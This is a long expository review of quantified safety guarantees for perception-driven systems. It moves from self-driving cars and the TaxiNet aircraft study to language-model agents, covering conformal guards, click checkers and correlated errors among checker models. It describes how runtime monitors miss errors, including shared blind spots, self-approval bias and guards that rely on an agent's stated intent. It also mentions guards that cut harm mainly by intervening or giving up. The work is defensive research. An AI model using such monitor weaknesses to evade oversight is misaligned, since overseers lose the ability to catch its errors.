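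Ordinary testing had not revealed these failures. Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had adjusted the system until it completed 100 runs of each scenario without a collision under typical random errors. But 100 runs without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 3%.

The dangerous sets of errors were also isolated, meaning that nearly identical sets were often harmless. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the dangerous sets, most of the crashes soon disappeared while the scores stayed high. Any particular dangerous set is therefore unlikely to occur by chance, but there may be many of them, and the researchers could not calculate their total probability.

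### Errors that make no difference

Many larger errors have no effect on safety. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 100 drives with perception failures, such as missed vehicles, imaginary obstacles and wrong speeds. The car didn't collide with anything in 76 of them. The researchers designed the drives by hand and put 40 of the missed or imaginary obstacles outside the car's path, so this isn't the rate to expect in ordinary driving.

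A car that stopped for every perception failure would be of little use. One monitor in the comparison allowed for the possibility that other road users might steer towards a collision, and it raised an alarm in about 94 of the 100 drives. Antonante and colleagues' own monitor compares the risk in the scene as the car perceives it with the risk in a corrected version, and raises an alarm only if the corrected version is much more dangerous. At its best setting, it caught 22 of the 24 collisions and raised five false alarms. But the test supplied a corrected scene that was close to the truth, whereas a real monitor would first have to detect that something was wrong.

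In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, for example by preventing an emergency stop. Using recordings of traffic on German motorways, they estimated that during 19.9% of driving time, missing the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. Human drivers there have about one severe accident per 100,000 hours. To match that rate, a self-driving car could miss a vehicle in a potentially severe way about once every 20,000 hours.

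This calculation assumes that misses are equally likely in safe and dangerous situations. If they were twice as common in dangerous situations as on average, the car would have twice as many accidents as the calculation predicts. A study of a taxiing aircraft shows how much error rates can differ between situations.

### From a table of errors to the chance of an accident

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. From a camera image, it estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle between the plane and the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how likely its errors are to cause two kinds of failure. The first is leaving the taxiway by moving more than 8 m from the line. The second is turning more than 35 degrees away from the line,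 which makes the plane hard to manoeuvre.

A mathematical model of the camera, the network and every kind of weather would be far too complex to analyse. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead used a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes one state for another. They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the headings into left, straight and right. They then counted TaxiNet's estimates on 11,108 images with known positions and headings.

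| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table gives the estimates of the plane's position. When the plane is on the centre line, TaxiNet places it there 84.2% of the time, to the right 14.8% and to the left 1%.

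If the plane appears to be on the line, the controller steers against its heading. If the plane appears to be left of the line, the controller turns it right, or keeps it straight if it already seems to be heading right. The rule for the right side is the mirror image.

The tables and rules, combined with a simple model of the plane's movement, give the probability of each possible next state. PRISM, a model checker, then computes the probability that the plane reaches a failure state within a given number of steps. One calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

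### One accuracy figure, two very different risks

TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 70% of the images, but this figure hides a large difference between left and right. Suppose the plane is on the centre line and heading left. Its heading fails if the controller turns it further left. With these tables, that happens only if TaxiNet places the plane to the right of the line and reads its heading as straight:

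0.148 × 0.043 ≈ 0.6%.

If the plane is heading right, its heading fails if the controller turns it further right. This happens if TaxiNet gets the position right but reads the heading as left, or if it places the plane to the left of the line and reads the heading as left or straight:

0.842 × 0.107 + 0.01 × 0.484 ≈ 9.5%.

The second risk is about 15 times the first. Most of it comes from TaxiNet reading a right heading as left. TaxiNet reads right as straight more than three times as often, but on the centre line the controller then usually lets the plane continue in the same direction. The plane drifts to the right, but its heading doesn't fail in that step.

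The errors also affect which situations the plane gets into. When the plane is going straight along the line, TaxiNet often reads its heading as left, so the controller turns it right, into the heading that TaxiNet reads least accurately. The quickest way to leave the taxiway takes three steps, and the published rates give the chance of each.

| Step | Leaving on the right | Leaving on the left |
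|---|---|---|
| The plane turns off the line | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| It goes straight instead of turning back | 19.9% | 2.8% |
| It goes straight again and leaves the taxiway | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| All three in a row | 0.9% | 0.006% |

The plane is more than 150 times as likely to leave on the right as on the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position on the plane may explain why TaxiNet reads left headings better.

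### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard that rejects images TaxiNet is likely to misread. The guard checks for certain patterns of activity inside the network. On a separate set of 5,554 images, TaxiNet had been off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees every time one of these patterns appeared. If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed.

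| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Heading accuracy | 70% | 76% |
| Heading failure in one step, heading left | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Heading failure in one step, heading right | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Leaving the taxiway within three steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |

Accuracy rose by only six percentage points, but the largest of these risks fell by half. The guard happened to remove many of the most dangerous errors, cutting the rate at which TaxiNet mistook right for left from 10.7% to 4.8%. A guard that removed only harmless errors could have raised accuracy just as much without making the plane safer.

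If every new image has an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row happen about once in 30 million decisions. Real rejections probably come in clusters, because fog or a dirty lens affects one image after another. The system would therefore stop more often than this estimate suggests, although it may be right to stop in those conditions.

### What the calculation assumes

The analysis assumes that the test images come from the same mix of conditions the plane will meet in use. It also multiplies the error rates for position and heading as if the errors were independent. If the same shadow tends to cause both, the 0.6% could be as high as 4.3%, the rate at which TaxiNet classifies a left heading as straight.

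In the model, errors are also independent from one step to the next. In reality, consecutive images are similar, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. The three-step departure requires repeated errors, so its true probability may be higher than 0.9%.

A zero in the table is also only an estimate. TaxiNet never classified left as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.14% at 95% confidence, which would raise the 0.6% to about 0.8%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the failure probabilities, but their software could do this only for very short runs. For most of the results, they also left out errors that never appeared in the data.

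### Bright and dark taxiways

The assumption that the images are representative can fail when the lighting changes. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images and 53.87% on the dark ones.

Each condition has its own table, which treats position and heading as a pair, so errors in the two no longer have to be independent. The difference between conditions is clearest for a plane on the centre line and heading right. In bright light, TaxiNet classified 258 such images correctly and misclassified one as a plane on the line heading left. In the dark, it classified 84 correctly and made that mistake 23 times.

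Watson and colleagues then analysed 40-step runs in which the light could change after 20 steps. The plane had at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and going straight.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Highest chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Random light at every step | Random light at every step | 30.7% |

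The last row corresponds to a single table for all the images. It overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. An operator who saw only that figure might reject the system altogether, even though banning its use in the dark would remove most of the risk.

Often nobody knows in advance in what order the conditions will come. Watson and colleagues' solution is to look for a condition on the plane's likely position and heading at the start of each 20-step segment. Under this condition, the chance of failure in the next segment must be at most ε, whether that segment is bright or dark. If the plane doesn't fail, the condition must also hold again at the end. The chance of failure over k segments, in any order, is then at most

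1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

They proved this with ε = 0.306 for segments that may be bright or dark, which gives a limit of 84% for five segments. For bright segments only, they proved it with ε = 0.01, which gives a limit of 4.9%.

The method requires listing the conditions beforehand and collecting images for each. It also assumes that the light changes abruptly, so dusk would need its own table. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the exact probabilities too seriously because the aircraft model is so simple. But the method gives a probability even when perception is poor, whereas a contract, which sets limits on a component's errors, doesn't quantify the risk if the component exceeds them.

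### A table for an agent

Developers could build a similar table for a language-model agent that has to tell whether a command succeeded or failed, or whether a database is for testing or live use. They would first collect tool outputs from cases where they know the true state by other means, such as inspecting the disk after each command. Like TaxiNet's table, which covers the camera and the network together, this one should cover the tool and the model together. If a tool reports "folder created" when there is no folder, that output belongs in the row for failed commands.

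The developers would then give each output to the agent in the middle of a realistic task and record what it does next. Asking it directly whether the command succeeded could prompt it to read more carefully than usual.

Suppose two agents are assigned to delete old test databases. Each sees 9,000 test databases and 1,000 production databases, and deletes every one it classifies as a test database.

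| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Test databases taken for production | 200 of 9,000 | 500 of 9,000 |
| Production databases taken for test | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| Chance of deleting a production database it sees | 10% | 1% |

Agent A is more accurate but ten times as likely to delete live data. Agent B leaves more old test databases behind, which wastes some storage.

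Salay and colleagues recommend performance measures for self-driving cars that count only hazardous errors, with a margin for the limited number of test cases. If m is the share of dangerous cases that the agent gets wrong and N is the number of such cases, their upper limit at 99% confidence is

m + 2.58 · √(m(1 − m)/N).

This gives 12.4% for agent A and 1.8% for agent B. N counts only the production databases, because adding test databases gives no information about this risk. The formula fails if the agent makes no errors, because the margin is then zero. In that case, 3/N is a reasonable upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence, so if an agent handled 300 production databases without a mistake, we could conclude only that its error rate is below about 1%.

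How dangerous an error is depends on what the agent does next. In Gupta's session, the agent caused harm by treating a failed command as a success. With a bank transfer, the opposite error may be worse, because an agent that mistakes a successful payment for a failed one may pay again.

Developers would also need separate tables for different conditions. Salay and colleagues divide their test cases by driving situation and by factors that affect perception, such as rain and lighting. For an agent, these factors might include the length of the tool output, an unfamiliar format, or whether the harness has recently summarised the history. Ordinary logs may contain very few production databases with confusing names, so developers would have to create such cases or seek them out.

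The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend for an agent than for TaxiNet, which processes each image separately. A language model processes each new result together with its earlier conclusions. In the running-total experiments, many models made more mistakes when their own history contained mistakes. A table based on isolated tool results would not capture this effect. Developers could measure part of it by retesting the same results with an earlier mistake in the agent's context.

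## Can a guarantee about reading be extended to a whole language-model agent?

Engineers can use a table of perception errors like TaxiNet's to calculate the probability of an accident. With a perception contract, they instead first work out which errors the rest of the system can tolerate, then test whether perception makes any others.

### Errors the system can tolerate

For each true state x, a contract M gives a set M(x) of estimates that the perception component may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

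- **Conformance:** the estimate that perception actually returns is always in M(x), in every state and under all the lighting or weather conditions considered.
- **Correctness:** the whole loop stays safe whichever estimates from M(x) perception returns, even if it returns the worst one every time.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the system is safe. Engineers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the machine, for which they have code and equations. They have no equation that describes every image a camera might take of a road, so they test conformance on data.

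A larger set of allowed estimates is easier for a neural network to stay within but harder to prove safe. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) made the sets as large as safety allowed. In their main example, a simulated electric car used a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. They divided the possible distances and angles into up to 160 cells and collected at least 300 images for each. In each cell, they fitted a simple formula to the network's typical estimate, then searched for the nearest estimate that would make the controller steer the car further off course. The set included every estimate closer than that. A program-analysis tool then checked the controller's code against these sets.

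In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell inside the set. Very few did elsewhere, including near the centre of the lane. When a car is almost perfectly placed, its placement can hardly avoid getting slightly worse, so the set allows almost no error there, although a small one would do no harm. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading a figure like 90% as the probability of a safe drive, because they sampled positions, angles and lighting evenly and a real car would not meet them in those proportions.

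### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. Their algorithm builds a contract from sample images and calculates every path the aircraft could take under that contract. If any path might leave a safe corridor, the algorithm removes the lighting conditions in which perception is worst, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor. One of the conditions it removed was nearly ideal daylight, in which glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the software to find its markings.

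The number of samples needed to measure conformance is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the acceptable gap between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the chance of a larger gap. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, this gives about 34,500. Li and colleagues used 40,000 and found that 92.4% of the estimates were in the permitted sets.

They then simulated 30 landings, and all of them were safe. About 1.4% of the estimates, or roughly 14 per landing, were outside the contract. The proof doesn't cover a landing with even one such estimate, so something else must have kept the aircraft safe. It probably moves so little between images that the next estimate can correct a bad one. An agent about to delete a folder doesn't have this protection. Thirty safe landings are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. But the contract did identify dangerous conditions, since eight of ten landings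 left the corridor in the lighting that the algorithm had removed.

### Acting on the riskiest possibility

A system in use has an estimate but not the true state, so it has to apply the contract in reverse. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a neural network to list the states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of them were true. For example, if the car ahead could be anywhere from 12 to 25 m away, the controller brakes for a car at 12 m.

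This requires any action that is safe in a riskier state to also be safe in a less risky one. For example, braking for a car that appears to be 12 m away is still safe if the car is actually 25 m away.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in 54 simulated drives, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Every drive was safe with perfect perception, but with real perception 45 ended in a collision or outside the lane, all of them in bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was missing from the list at some point.

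| Controller | Unsafe drives without the correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified steering | 15 | 15 |

All three controllers used the same perception system and correction. On separate test data, the list contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but an engineer couldn't tell from that figure alone whether to expect 6 safe drives or 15.

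### A contract for an agent that deploys software

Suppose an agent installs new versions of a program on servers. It may install freely on test servers but needs approval for production servers, which customers use. Before each installation, it reads the server's configuration to classify it as test or production.

| True state | Permitted readings | Forbidden reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test | test, production, unclear | none |
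| Production | production, unclear | test |

The harness installs without approval only if the reading is "test", and otherwise asks a person. Checking the five permitted combinations is enough to prove correctness. One leads to an installation on a test server and the other four lead to a question, so none leads to an unapproved installation on a production server. Mistaking a test server for a production server only causes a delay.

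The proof assumes that the harness enforces the rule and that the agent installs on the server it classified. If the agent reads the right record but copies the identifier from the wrong block, as in the earlier database example, it can satisfy this contract and still damage a production server. The contract would therefore also have to cover the identifier.

Conformance still needs testing. Suppose the agent takes a production server for a test server only 0.1% of the time, and makes 40 decisions a day about production servers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden error in a day is

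1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%,

or about one day in 25. To keep the risk below 1% over a year of 250 working days, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about three million test cases without an error.

A more practical approach is for the agent to recognise when it is unsure which kind of server it is using and treat the server as production. This is Miao and colleagues' rule, and it works because asking for approval is safe on either kind of server. The rule doesn't settle cases where neither assumption is clearly safer. For example, an agent that can't tell whether a payment went through risks paying twice if it retries and leaving the bill unpaid if it doesn't. Asking is still safe if the payment can wait.

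### Sets that usually contain the right answer

Conformal prediction is a way to decide which cases are doubtful. It returns a set of answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use it as follows:

1. Collect N cases with known answers and have the model assign a probability to each possible answer.
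2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new case, return every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 servers and α = 10%, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives "test" 70% and "production" 30%, the set contains both, and the harness sends the question to a person. If the model gives them 95% and 5%, the set contains only "test" and the installation goes ahead.

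The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among the old scores, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the lowest 90. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same source.

The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but if they are poor, the sets get larger and the system asks for help more often. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and the stronger PaLM 2 both chose the right plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases and PaLM 2 in 67%.

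The guarantee holds on average across all cases, so, like overall accuracy, it can hide a high rate of the one error that matters. Developers can avoid this by calibrating only on production servers. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls by setting a separate threshold for each type of argument.

### Fifty steps

If an agent takes 50 steps and at each one uses a prediction set with a 99% chance of containing the true answer, the chance that at least one set misses is at most 50 × 1% = 50%. It would be about 39% if the misses were independent, and 1% if they always happened in the same runs. These cases can't be distinguished by testing each step separately.

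Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's confidence can be accurate at every step without giving the right probability for the whole run. In their experiments with four models, errors at different steps of a run were related, and the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

If the error rates of the steps are added together, a 95% guarantee over 50 steps requires a 99.9% set at each step. That takes at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position calculated in the third step of the method is past the end of the list, and the set has to include every possible answer.

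KnowNo, a robot planner by Ren and colleagues, avoids the addition by calibrating on whole tasks. It scores each task by its worst step and computes q from these scores. In a new task, every set contains the right choice exactly when the worst step's score is within the threshold, so the 1 − α guarantee applies to the whole task. A 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 calibration tasks. Ren and colleagues used 400, partly to make the guarantee depend less on which tasks were sampled.

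Longer tasks still require a looser threshold, because the worst of 50 scores is usually worse than the worst of three. The sets therefore get larger and the robot asks more questions.

In one test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. The target success rate was 75%. In 50 trials, it chose the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with a 38% completion rate without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials.

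In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, a robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the plan but not the movements. The guarantee also assumes that the text describing the scene to the model is correct. To protect an agent against misreading, developers would have to calibrate on raw tool outputs and establish the right answers independently.

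### Tests on software agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply a related method, conformal risk control, to agents that operate phones. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the action goes ahead only if the score is below a threshold. From n calibration actions, the method chooses the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

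This limits how many harmful actions are carried out, as a share of all proposed actions. Feng and colleagues describe α = 1% as meaning that at most 1% of the actions carried out automatically are harmful, but that doesn't follow. If the guard lets through only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it lets through could be harmful. The limit is also an average per proposed action, so with α = 1%, runs of 50 proposed actions could still average 0.5 harmful actions carried out per run.

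They tested the guard on 150 phone tasks designed to lead to harm through misuse, planted instructions or the agent's own mistakes.

| | AutoGLM, a phone agent without the guard | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Accuracy in deciding when to intervene (F1 score) | 39.6% | 85.3% |
| Unnecessary interventions | 1.6% | 19.2% |

CORA was much better at deciding when to intervene, but its harm rate was no lower. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can keep its harm rate low by giving up early. On 150 harmless tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily only 0.4% of the time. The researchers wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data, which makes the test more demanding but means the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

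Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on whole runs instead. They combine the risk scores S₁, S₂, … of the steps into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…,

so five steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a total of 0.41. The system accepts a run if its total is below a threshold. If the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, the chance that a run fails and the system accepts it anyway is at most α. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

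The most realistic test used a program that searched for text passages and sometimes called a counting tool, but it involved no language model. The tasks became harder halfway through. The target was 8%.

| Calibration method | Failed runs that the system accepted | Runs in which it intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% | 56.4% |
| Whole run, fixed | 22.9% | – |
| Whole run, adjusted to current conditions | 5.5% | 86.4% |

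The last method met the target mostly by intervening. If the 5.5% is a share of all runs, as the paper's definition implies, about 40% of the runs the system accepted had failed.

A check at the end of a run also comes too late to prevent a deletion. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run after any step, but their theorem limits only how often the alarm goes off without cause, not how often it misses a run that is going wrong.

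### One changed digit

For robots, a limit on how fast perception error grows between positions lets engineers test some positions and draw conclusions about those in between. Text has no such limit, because changing one digit in an identifier can make it refer to a production database instead of a test database.

Contracts and conformal prediction don't need this limit if the possible answers form a short list. Tools can help by returning typed fields, which accept only certain kinds of value. For example, a field called "environment" might allow only "test" or "production", while free text could describe the server in countless ways. The contract also needs to include only the states that affect the decision, such as whether a server is in production, and can leave out details like how much memory it has. For identifiers, the harness could give the agent a list of existing servers to choose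 from, and conformal prediction could return a set from that list.

Developers can't assume that an agent that reads one format correctly will read a similar one correctly, so they have to test each combination of conditions separately. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 300 error-free cases for each combination, or 3,600 cases for 12 combinations.

Typed fields also don't help if their contents are wrong. If someone has labelled a production server "test", the agent can read the label correctly and still break the contract.

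### Inputs that depend on earlier actions

An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the steps of a run aren't exchangeable. Calibrating on whole runs solves part of this problem, because then only the runs have to be exchangeable. But adding a guard can change the runs. For example, if a person corrects the agent at step 10, the later steps may be unlike anything in the calibration data.

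Ren and colleagues calibrate only on sequences in which every earlier choice was right. In a new task, the robot stays on such a sequence as long as each set contains the right choice. If the set contains only one choice, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the person picks the right one. The first set that leaves out the right choice counts as a failure, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

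This requires somebody to determine the right choice at every step of the calibration tasks. Doing so for 400 short tasks took Ren and colleagues about four hours, but software tasks with hundreds of steps would take much longer. Developers could reduce the work by calibrating only the decisions that can do serious harm, such as those just before an installation. They would still have to collect new runs after changing the model or its tools.

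### When conditions change

Even whole runs are no longer exchangeable when the tools, users or tasks change. In Opoku and Banahene's test, the fixed threshold let through almost three times as many failures as the target allowed.

One reply is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current use. Feng and colleagues propose doing this by app. If 10% of the calibration actions are in a banking app but a user spends 40% of the time there, the banking cases count four times as much. This weighting can't help with an app that never appears in the calibration data.

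Opoku and Banahene give more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. Their theorem then allows for an extra risk of L·W, where W measures how far current runs are from the weighted calibration runs, and L is the most that risk can change per unit of distance. L is again a slope limit, but for whole runs instead of single words, and developers have to estimate it from data. In one test, the estimated margin for drift and limited data was 67.5 percentage points, against a target of 8%, so the theorem guaranteed almost nothing. The system still accepted failed runs only 0.3% of the time, because it intervened in 97.7% of runs.

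Developers can also keep recalibrating the threshold during use. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) does this with online conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold as new results come in. On questions that require combining several facts, the method reached the chosen reliability at up to 30% lower cost than other cost-saving methods. But adjusting the threshold after a mistake doesn't undo irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

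Limiting automatic operation to tested conditions, as Li and colleagues did with lighting, is safer for irreversible actions. The deployment agent could install automatically only when the tool version and output format match those tested, and ask a person otherwise. But if it made 40 decisions a day and asked for help with 58% of them, as the robot arm did, it would ask about 23 questions a day. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person answers every question correctly.

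## How much protection does a second check give?

People sometimes give an agent the wrong answer, and the models and programs that check its work also make mistakes. A check only helps if it catches the agent's errors, and whatever caused an error may also cause the check to miss it.

Take the agent that is about to delete a folder because it believes all 500 files have copies. Developers could add several kinds of check.

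| Check | Example | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the state back | List the files on the new server after copying | A copy that failed partway | A wrong listing from an outdated cache |
| Ask a second model | Have it read the same tool output | A misreading | A false tool result |
| Compare with another source | Count the files on both disks | A false report from the copying tool | An error in data that both sources use |
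| Apply a fixed rule | Block the deletion unless the counts match | Any error that breaks the rule | 500 copies, some of them empty |
| Ask the user | Show the command and wait for approval | A misunderstood request | Anything the prompt leaves out |

Timing matters as well. Listing the files before the deletion can prevent the loss, while listing them afterwards can only reveal it.

### Two readers with the same blind spot

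Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats two safeguards at once. Suppose two models read each tool result, each misreads 5% of them, and the harness acts only if the models agree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05², or 0.25%, of cases.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a confusing column heading. This cause misleads both models in 2.5% of cases. In the other 97.5%, each model errs on its own with probability q. Each model's total is still 5%, so

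0.025 + 0.975·q = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 2.56%.

The chance that both are wrong is

0.025 + 0.975·q² ≈ 2.6%.

The second model has cut the error rate roughly in half, when independent errors would have cut it by a factor of 20.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Two models both wrong | Three models all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
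| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding a third model barely helps in the last two rows, because more models can't remove an error they all share.

If a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always agree. If the models are reading an amount or an identifier, independent errors will usually produce two different answers, and the harness can detect the disagreement. Errors with a shared cause are more likely to produce the same wrong answer twice.

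### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among models that judge which of two answers is better. They used the correlation ρ between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. For two models with the same error rate p,

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p).

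GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91–93% accurate, but their errors were correlated (average ρ = 0.56). Pairs of these models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At an error rate of 8%, both models in a pair would be wrong in about 5% of cases instead of 0.6%.

The researchers also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges,

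n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

By this formula, the three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five small models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures statistical evidence and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Choosing a model from another company made little difference to the correlation. A much weaker model lowered it, to an average of 0.07 between leading and small models, but a weak checker objects to many correct answers. We can use Hossain and colleagues' averages to estimate how each kind of checker would affect a model that is 92% accurate.

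| Second model | Errors it would catch | Correct answers it would dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate | 40% | 4% |
| A small model, 66% accurate | 55% | 33% |

The small model catches more errors, but it would interrupt the agent on a third of its correct answers.

Studies of multiple-choice questions also find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. *Pramana* (2026) reports that study's result as about 60% across more than 350 models. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below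 the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements, and found that the models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding. But if the overlap is the number of shared errors divided by the number that either model made, then for two models with equal error rates, an overlap of 20.6% means that about a third of each model's errors are also made by the other.

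Models are even worse at checking their own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a model that accepts 40% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 61% and 85% of its own.

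None of these studies tested how models read tool results, so the exact correlations may not apply there. A confusing table could mislead every model, while a random slip in reading a long list may affect only one. Even two models with independent reading errors would both accept a false result from the same tool.

### A guard for clicks

A computer-use agent that checks whether its own click is safe relies on the same perception that may have caused the error. Liu and colleagues therefore built a guard that runs outside the agent and checks each click in two ways. The first check compares a small square of the screenshot around the click with reference pictures of permitted and forbidden targets. The second compares the agent's written reason for the click with examples of permitted and forbidden intentions. The guard blocks the click if either check flags it.

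They tested the guard on 260 screenshots of professional software, with one correct click and three simulated wrong clicks on each. In its best configuration, the guard judges each click from the picture and uses the text only to reject additional clicks. This caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. Using the picture alone, the guard caught 83.1% of the wrong clicks. The check takes about 14 milliseconds, much less time than the model takes to choose its next action.

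Three quarters of the clicks in the test were wrong, a far higher share than a good agent would make. If an agent made 1,000 clicks and 50 were wrong, a guard with these rates would block about 44 of the wrong clicks and about 106 of the correct ones. About 6 wrong clicks would get through, and most of the blocks would be false alarms.

Real wrong clicks may also be harder to catch than simulated ones. The guard checks a square 100 pixels wide, so if the agent misses a small icon by ten pixels, the square looks almost the same as for a correct click. The guard did worst in programs with small, similar-looking toolbar icons.

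Checking an agent's written reason protects less against a perception error than against a harmful plan. An agent that presses "Delete" by mistake may sincerely write that it is archiving a message. In a separate test with identical grey buttons, the text check caught all ten dangerous actions and the picture check caught none, but the agent's stated reasons in that test openly described the harm, such as sending stolen access keys.

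Liu and colleagues list four kinds of harm that their guard doesn't cover:

- harmful text that the agent types, such as an email or a terminal command;
- a series of clicks that are harmless one by one but do damage together;
- attacks designed to fool the guard itself;
- buttons and intentions unlike any of its reference examples.

A guard that uses the agent's own screenshot would also miss a button that has moved since the agent took it.

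Lee and colleagues found that earlier checking models often relied on what the agent said it was clicking and approved clicks that landed elsewhere. One of these models lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate on three sets of computer tasks from 41.4% to 36.1%. Lee and colleagues' checker marks the proposed click on the screenshot with a red cross and examines what is under it. In training, they hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the examples so that the checker would learn to use the screenshot. This checker raised the success rate to 50.4%, though it also gave the agent a summary of its progress, which may account for part of the gain.

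### Withholding answers at random

A check on tool use can appear to work only because it stops the agent from answering. If a check withheld a third of an agent's answers at random, the agent would give a third fewer wrong answers, but also a third fewer correct ones. A useful check has to withhold a larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones.

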